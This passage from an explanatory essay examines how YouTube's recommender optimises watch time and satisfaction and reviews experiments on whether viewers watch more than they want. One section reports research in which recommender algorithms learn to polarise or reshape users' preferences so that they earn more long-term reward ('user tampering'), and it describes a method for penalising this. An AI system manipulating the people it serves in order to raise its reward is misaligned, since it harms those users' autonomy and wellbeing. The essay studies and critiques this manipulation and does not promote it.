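Suppose the reward is minutes watched and *γ* is 0.9. Video A holds a viewer for 10 minutes, after which she closes the app, so it earns 10. Video B holds her for 6 minutes and leads her to watch two more videos of 6 minutes each, so it earns 6 + 5.4 + 4.9 = 16.3. This system would therefore choose B, whereas one that counted only the next video's minutes would choose A.

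The total can't show why she carried on. B may have been the first part of a good course, or it may have put her in a state where stopping was hard.

The software also had to learn from records of what earlier versions had recommended, and this can go badly wrong. Imagine a good video that earns ten times the reward of a poor one, and an old system that showed the poor one 95% of the time. Learning from those records without a correction produces a system that picks the good video with a probability of only

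(10 × 0.05) ÷ (10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) = 34%

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by giving extra weight to examples of choices that the old system had rarely made. They also adjusted the software so that it would not focus only on the single best video, since YouTube shows many recommendations at once.

They tested the changes one after another on live traffic:

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
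|---|---|---|
| Learning from some randomly varied recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correcting for the old system's choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting for several recommendations at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

These percentages are small, but YouTube's total watch time is very large. It reached a billion hours a day in 2016, and the last gain, if it had applied to all of that viewing, would have added 8.5 million hours a day.

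The paper's stated aim was to maximise "each user's long term satisfaction", but its main measure was viewing time. When people watched more videos but viewing time did not change, the engineers took this as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. They may have been right, but they reported no survey answers to check this. This was more than two years after YouTube's turn towards satisfaction.

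Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tried a similar idea in the ranker for the home page. The existing system scored each video partly by the engagement it would bring immediately. They replaced that part with an estimate of long-term engagement and kept the other predictions as they were. For a clicked video, the estimate was roughly:

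long-term value = engagement now + the sum, over the videos on the next page, of (chance of a click × long-term value)

The value of today's video depends on the value of tomorrow's, so training starts with rough estimates and improves them repeatedly. The method, called SlateQ, made the calculation manageable by valuing each video individually instead of every possible page of videos. It gave less weight to engagement that came after a longer gap, and the engineers did not disclose how many days ahead it looked.

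In a three-week live test, people whose home page used the new estimate had more engagement time per session than people whose home page used the old one. The engineers called the gain consistent and statistically significant. This is good evidence that looking further ahead can increase viewing, but it doesn't show whether people were glad to watch more.

### Putting the survey into the reward

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward measures, so the next step was to include satisfaction in the reward. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's engineers did this on a large, unnamed platform. The evidence that it was YouTube is strong. The work builds directly on Chen's system, and a later YouTube paper describes its main reward as similar to the satisfaction measure in the first version of the paper, *Reward Shaping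 for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021).

They first looked at more than two million viewings or similar interactions that had a survey answer. People who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same share. Much of what people thought therefore could not be inferred from their behaviour.

Only about 2% of people who received a survey answered it, and the platform had one answer for every few thousand records of engagement. The answers were also mostly favourable, perhaps because people reply more readily about things they enjoyed. A model trained on them without correction could do quite well by predicting that everybody is satisfied with everything, so the engineers made unfavourable answers count three to five times as much during training, then adjusted the predictions back to realistic levels.

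They multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted chance of a good rating. This alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase the satisfying kind. A cut-off worked better, so that an item earned nothing at all if its predicted chance of a good rating was below 0.75. Three invented videos show the difference:

| | Minutes | Chance of a good rating | Minutes × chance | With the cut-off |
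|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 20 | 0.70 | 14 | 0 |
| Video B | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 9 |
| Video C | 15 | 0.80 | 12 | 12 |

A loses its lead only when the cut-off applies. C still ranks above B because viewers watch it for longer, though they would probably rate B higher. Above the cut-off, each minute watched counts as much as before.

The live test lasted more than a month. Engagement that a separate model classed as satisfying rose by 0.23%, and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals by 3.03%, although the engineers had not trained the satisfaction model on either. One- and two-star answers to real surveys fell by 1.89%. These results are better evidence of value to viewers than anything YouTube published about the 2012 switch, because they include viewers' own judgements. The test also shows how slowly YouTube had changed, since the comparison group's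 version of this candidate generator was still learning from engagement alone.

By 2024 a measure of this kind was the main target of YouTube's final ranking. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, replaced the hand-designed formula that had combined the various predictions. Their system learns to combine them so as to raise "long-term user satisfaction", and YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and Shorts. It orders videos by this score:

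score = click ÷ (click + leave) × lift

"Click" is the chance that a viewer who looks at the video in the list clicks on it, and "leave" is the chance that they abandon the list at that point. "Lift" is how much more satisfaction YouTube expects over time if they click than if they abandon the list. Suppose a cooking video has a 10% chance of a click, a 5% chance of the viewer leaving and a lift of 6. Its score is 10 ÷ 15 × 6 = 4. A quiz clip with a 20% chance of each and a lift of 7 scores 20 ÷ 40 × 7 = 3.5. The cooking video ranks higher, although it is half as likely to be clicked, because viewers are four times as likely to leave at the quiz clip.

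Wu and colleagues subtract the value of leaving because someone who leaves one list may return through another. When they set that value to zero in a test, satisfaction from the list beside the video rose, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%.

That calculation counts only what people later do on YouTube. If a viewer leaves the list and goes to sleep, the sleep adds nothing to the calculated value of leaving unless it makes her more satisfied with YouTube afterwards. The two-selves model had a term, *W*, for the value of whatever else a person might do with the time. YouTube's formula has no equivalent, so a system built this way can learn to rank good videos above bad ones without learning when a viewer would be better off leaving.

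The new system also has secondary objectives, which the paper does not name. Engineers set a minimum level for each one, and the software adjusts the weights to meet those minimums. YouTube therefore no longer has a fixed list of weights that it could publish.

### Whether a recommender can gain by changing its viewers

Some AI-safety researchers think that long-term rewards create a danger that surveys would not remove. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by finding what people like, or by changing people so that their clicks become more predictable. It can do the second without understanding anybody, if it learns that certain recommendations now lead to more reward later.

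What the system recommends depends on how far ahead it counts viewing time. Suppose that ordinary news holds a viewer for 10 minutes on every visit. Angry political videos hold him for 6 minutes on the first visit, but they make him want more, so they hold him for 14 minutes on each later visit. A system that counts only one visit will choose the news. Over two visits, the choices tie at 20 minutes. Over five, the angry videos hold him for 62 minutes and the news for 50, so the system gains viewing time by changing what he wants.

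Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "user tampering". In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), they simulated a service that recommends political content. Their algorithm consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably.

Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a way to stop recommenders from manipulating users' preferences. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before it was released. They then compared the predicted changes with a "safe" range, such as how preferences would drift without the recommender's influence, and penalised the system for leaving that range. In simulations, the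 penalised recommender avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged.

The simulations show that ordinary learning methods, when set to maximise long-term reward, will learn to polarise users whom repeated exposure can polarise. But the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond, so the results are not evidence about YouTube. It would take experiments on real viewers to find out whether, and how often, they can be polarised this way. YouTube's live tests measured viewing, ratings and similar responses, which cannot show whether a recommendation met an existing taste or created a new one.

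The argument that recommenders gain by changing people's tastes also requires a longer horizon than YouTube's published systems have. Chen's reward covered only 4 to 10 hours, which leaves little time for a change in someone's politics to raise it. Wu's system learns from records of the past few days. But a few hours is long enough for a system to be rewarded for keeping a tired person awake, so the short horizon weakens the case about changed tastes much more than the case about self-control. Engineers also choose the versions that do best in live tests, and this could favour a version that changes people even if no single algorithm optimises over so long a period.

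Counting later visits may also lead a system to avoid recommendations that annoy people, because it loses reward if they come to resent YouTube and stay away. In one of Ie's simulations, the best long-term method earned about 2% more reward than the short-term one and recommended items of higher average quality. This result also depended on how the researchers had programmed the simulated users.

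Not every change in taste is harmful. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who gets a recommendation for jazz because other tennis fans like it, though she may never have watched a jazz video. If she comes to love jazz, YouTube has changed her preferences, and few people would want a penalty to prevent that. To use Carroll's method, somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable. The drift that would occur without a recommender is a convenient standard, but not obviously the right one. The objection on Russell's side that I find hardest to dismiss is that a company that never measures these changes can't distinguish harmless ones, such as a new love of jazz, from harmful ones, such as growing anger.

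### Language models choose the candidates

Since then, the largest change has been in how YouTube finds candidate videos. In October 2025, a team from YouTube and Google DeepMind, including Goodrow, described a system built on Gemini, Google's language model (He, Heldt and colleagues, *PLUM*, 2025). The model takes a person's watch history as input and generates the next item, much as it would generate the next word in a text.

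For this to work, the language model needs video identifiers that describe content, and ordinary identification numbers contain no such information. PLUM gives each video a "semantic ID", a short series of codes based on features of its content. The first code is one of 2,048 and captures the broadest differences between videos. The second is one of 1,024 and describes what the first left out, and each later code adds finer detail. Two videos about sailing knots would probably share their first codes. The engineers also made the codes more similar for videos that people often watch together, reusing the idea behind the recommendations of 2010.

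The model then went through two rounds of training. In the first, it read viewing histories along with titles, descriptions and speech transcripts, and learned to connect the codes with ordinary language. In the second, it learned to produce the codes of the video a person had clicked on, given their recent history and other details. Each click carried a reward that the engineers had designed by hand, and clicks with higher rewards appeared more often in training. A click with a reward of 3 would appear about three times as often as one with a reward of 1. The engineers say the selection used signals of engagement and satisfaction in one set of experiments, but they don't give the formula.

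They compared the model's recommendations with those of YouTube's best existing candidate generator. A figure of 1 means no difference:

| | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of videos recommended | 2.60 | 13.24 |
| Click rate | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Time watched per view | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Share of the video watched per view | 1.32 | 1.03 |

For long videos, people clicked more often, stayed for less time and saw more of each video, so the model must have been choosing shorter ones. Multiplying the relative changes in click rate and time per view gives 1.02, so each recommendation brought in about as many minutes as before. A system that optimised only the length of each view would not have traded longer views for more clicks. For Shorts, both the click rate and the time per view rose.

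When YouTube added PLUM's suggestions to its existing pool, its measure of satisfaction rose by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, compared with adding more suggestions from the old generator. PLUM now supplies candidate videos for several of YouTube's main feeds, where other software still ranks them.

A language model can extract far more information about a video's content than data on who watched it provides. YouTube could use that information to find a better pottery lesson, or to find gossip that a particular person will have more trouble turning off. The model gets better at whichever of these it is rewarded for, so the move to language models does not by itself show whether the feed exploits viewers' weak points.

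### What the system predicted in 2026

*Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent description of the rest of the system. A large model predicts how someone will respond to a video or notification, including how likely they are to click, save, like or dismiss it and how long they will watch. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, uses these predictions to decide what to show or whether to send a notification.

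They improved on this by predicting combinations of responses. In their example, a viewer has a 20% chance of clicking on a video and a 10% chance of saving it. If the two were unrelated, both would happen 2% of the time, but the true figure might be 5%. Separate predictions can't distinguish videos that people click on and save because they want to watch them again from videos they want to watch only once.

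When used for notifications, the new predictions increased the number of people using YouTube each day by 0.17% and valued watch time by 0.19%. The system sent 7.21% fewer notifications, and 1.05% fewer people opted out of them. Fewer interruptions that people find more useful are hard to object to, but the result also shows that a company can bring people back more often while bothering them less. In tests on the home page and the list beside videos, the predictions raised valued watch time by between 0.05% and 0.08% and reduced how often YouTube showed videos it classed as low quality.

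Valued watch time was thus still one of YouTube's headline measures in 2026, five years after Goodrow described it. It is a better proxy than plain watch time because it leaves out viewing that people would rate poorly. But it is still measured in minutes, and the easiest way to raise it may be to keep people watching things they like for longer than they intended.

### Swipes and replays

Viewers don't click on each Short before it plays, so the software has to infer their interest from what they do once the clip is playing. A quick swipe is the closest equivalent to not clicking, while watching to the end or letting the clip repeat suggests interest.

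The guidance that YouTube gives creators has no separate rule for swipes or replays. PLUM's records of viewing history include the time watched and the share of the video watched. For a clip of 30 seconds they would look like this, unless YouTube caps the share at 1:

| What the viewer does | Seconds watched | Share watched |
|---|---|---|
| Swipes away after 3 seconds | 3 | 0.1 |
| Watches once, then swipes | 30 | 1.0 |
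| Lets it play two and a half times | 75 | 2.5 |

A replay doesn't always mean that the viewer wanted to see the clip again. Some viewers may love a joke or need to see a step in a recipe again, but others may have put the phone down, or not noticed the repeat because the clip's end runs smoothly into its beginning. Creators who want more watch time have a reason to make clips that loop this smoothly.

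The feed also collects evidence quickly. Ten minutes of 20-second clips gives the software 30 responses, while one ten-minute video gives it a single click and a record of how long the viewer stayed. The software can therefore follow a change of mood within one sitting if its models update fast enough. Surveys can't collect responses this often because viewers wouldn't tolerate a question after every clip.

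A swipe shows which clip a viewer wants to stop watching, but not whether she wants to stop watching Shorts altogether. A teenager who wants to put the phone down but keeps swiping leaves much the same record as one who is enjoying herself.

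## From 2018 to 2026: experiments on whether people watch more than they want

YouTube's records can't show whether a teenager who keeps swiping would rather have stopped, so researchers outside the company have tried other methods. They have paid people to stay off their phones, let them set limits in advance, switched off autoplay and had automated viewers follow the recommendations. Many of these studies cover several apps, or a service other than YouTube, so their results may not apply equally to YouTube.

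### Bonuses and limits

The most informative of these experiments appears in *Digital Addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022). The economists recruited American adults in spring 2020 through adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an Android app that checked every five seconds which other app was on the screen. The results cover 1,933 people's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Before the treatments began, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six, including 69 on Facebook and 23 on YouTube.

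At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly everybody else said they used them too much. Those who said too much wanted to cut their use by about a third. Saying this in a survey doesn't commit people to anything, so Allcott and colleagues tested whether people would act on it.

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This came to $2.50 for each hour given up. Use of the six apps fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with participants not offered the payment. The bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. The lasting difference suggests that use is partly habit, since people who cut down found it easier to keep their use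 down. It doesn't show that the original use was unwanted, because people will also give up things they enjoy for money.

The second treatment tested that more directly. A random 60% of participants, some of whom also had the bonus, received a feature that let them set a daily limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide in advance. Participants who reached a limit could ask for more time, but most had to wait two to 20 minutes for it or could not get it at all.

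Although nobody paid participants to use the feature, 89% set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

These people chose to limit their own use, kept to that choice for three months and valued having a way to enforce it. That is good evidence that they had been using the apps more than they wanted. It applies to YouTube, but less than to Facebook. The limits would have cut daily use by 20 minutes on Facebook, 10 in web browsers, eight on YouTube and six on Instagram if people had followed them strictly and otherwise kept their previous habits.

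Some of the time they saved went to other screens. Participants with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps and reported spending about four more minutes on the six services on other devices. That leaves about six of the 22 minutes for everything else. The four-minute figure depends on memory, so both it and the six-minute remainder are shaky. But a person who limits YouTube on a phone can easily watch it on the television instead, and the limit would seem to have worked if only phone use were measured.

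Allcott and colleagues also asked people to predict their future use, reminding them of their recent use and offering a small reward for accuracy. People without either treatment underestimated their use by only six minutes a day, or 4%. On average, this is close to the two-selves model, in which people foresee how a visit will go. Some people may lose two hours every night and be surprised each time, but they were not typical of this group. Because the predictions were averaged over three weeks, the small error could still hide many evenings when people used much more than they expected.

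### Where the 31% comes from

*Digital Addiction* is best known for finding that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these six apps. This is nearly twice the 16% reduction Allcott and colleagues measured when they gave people limits, and the difference comes from a model of habit.

In the model, using the apps for an extra minute a day during one three-week period increases use in later periods. The economists estimated from how quickly the bonus's effect faded that the increase would be 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. Continuing the series gives a total of about 0.49. Someone who had long been free of self-control problems would therefore use the apps less, both because they would resist temptation today and because their habit would be weaker.

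The direct effect is 24.3 minutes a day, the reduction during the first three weeks with limits. If *E* is the full long-run reduction, then:

*E* = 24.3 + 0.49 × *E*

*E* = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

48 ÷ 153 ≈ 31%

Allcott and colleagues point out a problem with this calculation. If habits worked this way, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Perhaps people gradually lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or habits respond differently to limits than to money. Until the reason is known, the 16% estimate is more reliable than the 31%.

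Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes the limits completely eliminated self-control problems, although people often took extra time after reaching them. Allcott and colleagues tried 19 other versions of the calculation, and most gave a larger effect, as did adjusting the sample to resemble American adults in general.

Limits may have less effect in ordinary life than they did in the study. Surveys guided participants to set limits that matched their ideal use, and the economists expect that the feature would have had less effect without that guidance. The study also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88% of participants said they were using their phones more than before. The effects stayed fairly steady as the pandemic changed over three months, which makes it less likely that they depended on lockdowns.

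Participants varied widely around the average. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute less than 10 minutes a day to self-control problems for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. As with the children in Ofcom's tracking study, a minority accounts for much of the total.

Cutting down had modest benefits. Both groups said they lost less sleep to their phones and less often used them for longer than they intended. The bonus raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, anxiety or depression, though the surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use.

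The brief also urges caution in applying the results to the present. The data come from 2020, before short videos took up so much of people's time, and from adults with an average age of 34. The effects were similar among participants under 30, but the study included nobody under 18. Allcott and colleagues think teenagers may have more trouble with self-control than adults and may get more out of these apps. A test with self-set limits might reveal little about teenagers, since a 14-year-old may have no settled view of how much use is good for her.

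The experiment did not change any app's feed, so its results would look much the same whether YouTube's ranking had learned to exploit tired people or YouTube was simply enjoyable and always in reach. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance to do without it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. To apply this test to YouTube, researchers have to change one feature at a time.

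### Turning off autoplay

The best experiment on autoplay with adults used Netflix, which normally starts the next episode after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. In summer 2023, Schaffner and colleagues randomly assigned 76 American adults to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days (*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, 2024). All of them watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. Afterwards, the participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who could compare the study period with the six months before it.

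Among people who had previously watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions averaging 56 minutes, turning off autoplay reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes. The pause between videos grew by 24 seconds. The time between sessions did not clearly change, so people seem to have started watching as often as before but stopped sooner.

The result for session length is more convincing than the one for daily viewing. Sessions stayed about the same length in the group that kept autoplay and became shorter in the group without it. Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because being in a study made people think about Netflix more, and the 21 minutes is the difference between a large rise and a smaller one. With only 38 people in each group, a few who had an unusual fortnight could have changed that difference considerably.

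Netflix's records also include episodes that played while nobody was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep, so some of the reduction may have been in these unwatched episodes.

Afterwards, about half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on. Many said autoplay was convenient, and one didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote control. About a third planned to leave it off. One of them had noticed that having to start each episode made it obvious when they had reached the third episode. The other 13% were undecided. Everyone in the group answered without knowing how much less they had watched.

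By the test Allcott and colleagues propose, about a third of this small group didn't want autoplay and half found it convenient. Some of those who found it convenient may have preferred what they were used to, like the one who said, "I like putting things back like they were." Schaffner argued in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* that five seconds hardly gives viewers time to reconsider why they came. This is a fair point about the design, but a viewer who reconsiders may still want another episode.

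YouTube's autoplay works in much the same way as Netflix's, so it probably also lengthens sessions, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Series made up 86% of the time participants spent on Netflix, and the next episode continues a story the viewer has already chosen. On YouTube, software usually picks the next video, and the viewer may care less about it. YouTube's videos are also shorter, so autoplay removes more decisions per hour, though each decision takes only a tap if the phone is already in the viewer's hand.

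The Netflix result probably applies best to YouTube on television, which accounts for a growing share of viewing. Almost all the participants watched Netflix on a television at least some of the time, and the effort of finding the remote also matters when people watch YouTube that way. But the experiment concerns a feature that designers chose, so it provides no evidence that ranking software has learned to find people's weaknesses.

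### Recommendations and the sense of control

Recommendations are harder to judge than autoplay because people want some of them. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 120 Americans who used YouTube's phone app and watched at least three hours a week. Each had to name three things about the app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. The table shows the main answers.

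| What people named | Mentions | Share that said it reduced their control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, in total | 128 | 77% |
| – irrelevant ones | 42 | 100% |
| – relevant ones | 45 | 53% |
| – settings for changing them | 41 | 81% |
| Adverts | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |

The total for recommendations, which looks damning, combines quite different complaints. Some people said that dull or repetitive recommendations made them scroll further to find something worth watching. Such recommendations serve viewers badly, but they hardly exploit weak self-control. The critics' charge matches only the 24 or so answers in which people said that good recommendations reduced their control. One person wrote, "Some of the church videos are addicting and I keep watching them at night." Nearly as many said that good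 recommendations gave them more control, for instance by finding what they liked when they wanted it.

Playlists and subscriptions did well because people chose them in advance. Some respondents also said the end of a playlist was a good place to stop. Videos in a playlist start automatically, as they do with autoplay, which suggests that people object less to automatic playback than to videos they didn't choose.

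Lukoff and colleagues then asked 13 other users to try redesigned versions of the app. These users wanted more control when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe, but were happy to let the app choose when they wanted to relax. In Goodrow's bow-tie example, the short video suits someone in a hurry and the long one suits someone with a free evening, so a feed that can't distinguish between them will disappoint one of them.

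The survey recorded feelings about control, not how much anyone watched. Its participants were heavy users, with a median of 101 minutes a day on YouTube across all devices. They had to name things that reduced their control, even if they had noticed none. They may also have given themselves too much credit, since they credited willpower for feeling in control in 28 answers but blamed it for a lack of control in only one. The results show which features annoy people and give a reason to run experiments on recommendations, but they can't show that recommendations cause anyone to watch too much.

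### Changing the recommendations

To test that, researchers have to change the recommendations and keep everything else the same. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a test site built to resemble YouTube. Thirty university students used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The list beside each video offered similar videos for two days and a more varied selection for the other two. Half the students had the varied list first.

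Students watched longer when the list offered similar videos. With the varied list, they returned to the home feed more often, but they left the site at about the same rate with either list. The sample was tiny and the students had agreed to watch for a minimum time each day, so the study can't show how large the effect is on YouTube. It does suggest that the choice of videos can lengthen a session even if the page looks the same. Software trained on watch time could learn this pattern from its records and recommend more similar videos. The students may also have watched longer because they liked the similar videos better.

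A much larger commercial test suggests that better recommendations only slightly increase how often people watch. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), about two months of improvements to Netflix's recommendations raised the number of days people watched something by 0.21%. The paper compares this with an estimate, also from 2026, that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce those days by 4%.

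These figures help put Harris's 70% in perspective. Recommendations can account for most of what people watch and still add much less to how often they watch, because people who lost them would search for something or fall back on a channel they know. The comparison with Netflix is limited because YouTube has far more videos, so finding one without help is harder. Counting days also misses the effect critics worry about most, since it treats someone who watches for one hour every night the same as someone who watches for three.

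### Short videos and attention

People who watch more short videos tend to do worse on measures of attention and self-control. In a 2025 review, Nguyen and colleagues pooled 71 studies with almost 100,000 participants. They found that short-video use had moderate negative correlations with attention (−0.38) and impulse control (−0.41), where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

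Such correlations can't show that the videos cause the harm. People who find it hard to concentrate may prefer videos that end in 20 seconds, and a student who sleeps badly may both watch more and concentrate less. If poor self-control leads people to watch more, the correlation would still matter for the charge of exploitation, because the heaviest users would be the people least able to stop.

Chiossi and colleagues tested causation more directly in a laboratory experiment published in 2023. They gave 60 people a task that required remembering to do something later, then interrupted it. During the interruption, each person either used the short-video app TikTok, used Twitter, watched YouTube or did nothing in particular. Only the TikTok group became worse at remembering what they had meant to do. The researchers attributed this to the combination of short videos and rapid changes of subject.

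This result might help explain why people stay on an app longer than they meant to, since a person who has forgotten a plan can't follow it. However, the groups were small, and the researchers measured memory for a laboratory task, not whether people watched longer than they had planned. They also found no effect for YouTube, so if the explanation is right, it applies much better to Shorts than to YouTube's longer videos.

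Schaffner and colleagues mention another experiment, in which Jiang and Ma (2024) found that TikTok's design can reduce people's ability to think analytically. Neither experiment shows how long such effects last. Detecting a lasting loss of concentration, rather than a few minutes of poorer thinking after scrolling, would take a much longer trial.

Research on control is moving towards testing ways to interrupt the feed. *Can't Stop* (2026) examines how the situation and a person's traits affect gradual interventions against endless scrolling on short-video apps. This is worth studying because Allcott and colleagues found that self-control varies widely, so an interruption that helps one viewer may only irritate another.

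### Telling YouTube what you don't want

YouTube lets viewers mark a recommendation "Not interested". Some of Lukoff's participants used this option to resist their own impulses. One used it to hide tempting videos that weren't educational. If such clicks work, people can use them in a calm moment to influence what the feed will offer when their self-control is weaker.

Two studies of these buttons reached very different results. Mozilla ran the larger one between December 2021 and June 2022, with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Of these, 6,147 used the button at least once. The button sent YouTube one of four signals or nothing, depending on random assignment. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 24 research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the videos people had rejected. A computer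 model, trained partly on their judgements, estimated the similarity of the pairs of videos they had not seen.

According to Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of recommendations similar to a video the user had rejected, and removing the video from the viewing history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. One participant removed a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending videos from the same genre, including one about a man who ate 100 zinc gummies a day.

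Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of recommendations were too similar to a rejected video when the button sent no signal. If the buttons' percentage reductions applied to all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would cut the number from 23 per thousand to about 13, and "Not interested" would cut it to about 20. The buttons did little, but few recommendations were too similar to rejected videos even without them.

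In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick ran a sock-puppet audit, using automated accounts to test ways of removing a topic from YouTube's recommendations. In August 2022, each account watched up to half an hour of each of 40 videos on one topic, such as political news from the left or criticism of religion. It then repeatedly used one method to remove that topic. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations listed beside a video.

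| | Mozilla | Liu, Wu and Resnick |
|---|---|---|
| Who clicked | Volunteers | Automated accounts |
| How often | About five rejections per person, on any subject | Again and again, always on one topic |
| What else they did | Watched whatever they liked | Only clicked and reloaded the home page |
| What counted as unwanted | Any later video too similar to a rejected one | Any video from a list of channels on the topic |
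| Where they looked | Home page and list beside videos | Both, with separate results |
| Effect of "Not interested" | 11% fewer | 88% fewer on the home page |

The number of clicks could explain much of the gap. If each click on "Not interested" removed 11% of the remaining unwanted recommendations, 18 clicks would leave about 12% of them (0.89^18) and remove 88%. The real process is surely less tidy, but a button that has little effect after one click can still remove most unwanted recommendations after many.

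People also behave less consistently than the automated accounts, which pursued a single aim. A volunteer might reject a horror clip on Monday and watch two more on Thursday, and YouTube would then have good reason to recommend another. Volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's, which would blur the differences between the groups. Mozilla concedes that one click need not suppress a whole subject permanently, so its measure is strict in that respect.

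The studies' results differ on which button is best, and the number of clicks doesn't explain the difference. In a survey by Liu, Wu and Resnick, people who knew the buttons thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, as Mozilla had found. Both studies found that clicks have more effect on the home page than on the list beside a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube can better predict what will hold people's attention when they are already watching something, so it may give their past feedback less weight.

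This makes the buttons less useful to someone with a self-control problem. Someone who is up too late watching has usually left the home page and is choosing from the list beside a video or letting autoplay run. Viewers also can't use these buttons, or a swipe on Shorts, to tell YouTube that they want to stop for the night.

The findings show that YouTube's software responds to what people say they want, but slowly and unevenly, and that viewers bear much of the responsibility for correcting it. They do not show that YouTube has learned to exploit anybody. Mozilla also found that YouTube could easily collect more feedback. With the most active users left out, people who had the one-click button gave feedback 50 times per thousand videos watched, compared with 23 for people without it. Having the button did not lead them to watch fewer videos.

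### What the recommender adds to what viewers seek

An audit that records only what YouTube recommends to a person can't separate the software's influence from that person's tastes. Someone may watch many angry political videos because YouTube promotes them or because he looks for them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) developed a way to separate these two causes in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

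They began with the viewing histories of real people. Several automated accounts watched the same sequence of videos from one person's history, so that YouTube's software had the same information about all of them. One account then carried on with the videos that the person had gone on to watch. The others stopped following the person and picked from YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules. As *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* sets out, the researchers could then calculate the viewer's own contribution:

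effect of the viewer's choices = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following accounts watched

If a person's later viewing scored 0.8 on a partisanship scale and the accounts that follow recommendations scored 0.5, the person's own choices would have made that viewing 0.3 more partisan. If the accounts scored 0.9 instead, the recommendations would have been pushing the person toward more partisan videos than they wanted.

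On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people watched. The difference was greatest for people who watched the most partisan material. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewing mostly reflects what people prefer, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and that recommendations, if anything, make it less partisan.

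In a related test, accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. Whatever the account had watched before, the list beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, while the home page changed more gradually. This fits the results of Liu, Wu and Resnick, who found that an account's viewing history influenced the home page much more than the list beside a video.

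These results count against the claim that the ranking system has learned to make people's political tastes more extreme because this keeps them watching. *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025) also counts against it. In four experiments with just under 9,000 people, Liu, Hu and colleagues gave some people more partisan recommendations on a site built to resemble YouTube, but could not detect any short-term effect on their attitudes. Both studies could have missed effects that take months to build up.

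Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method can't settle the question of self-control, because they measured what automated accounts watched, not how long a person would have stayed. An automated account follows recommendations for as long as its program runs. A recommender could lead an angry viewer towards milder videos and still keep him up until two in the morning.

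## From 2020 to 2026: whether YouTube's products for children are built around time spent

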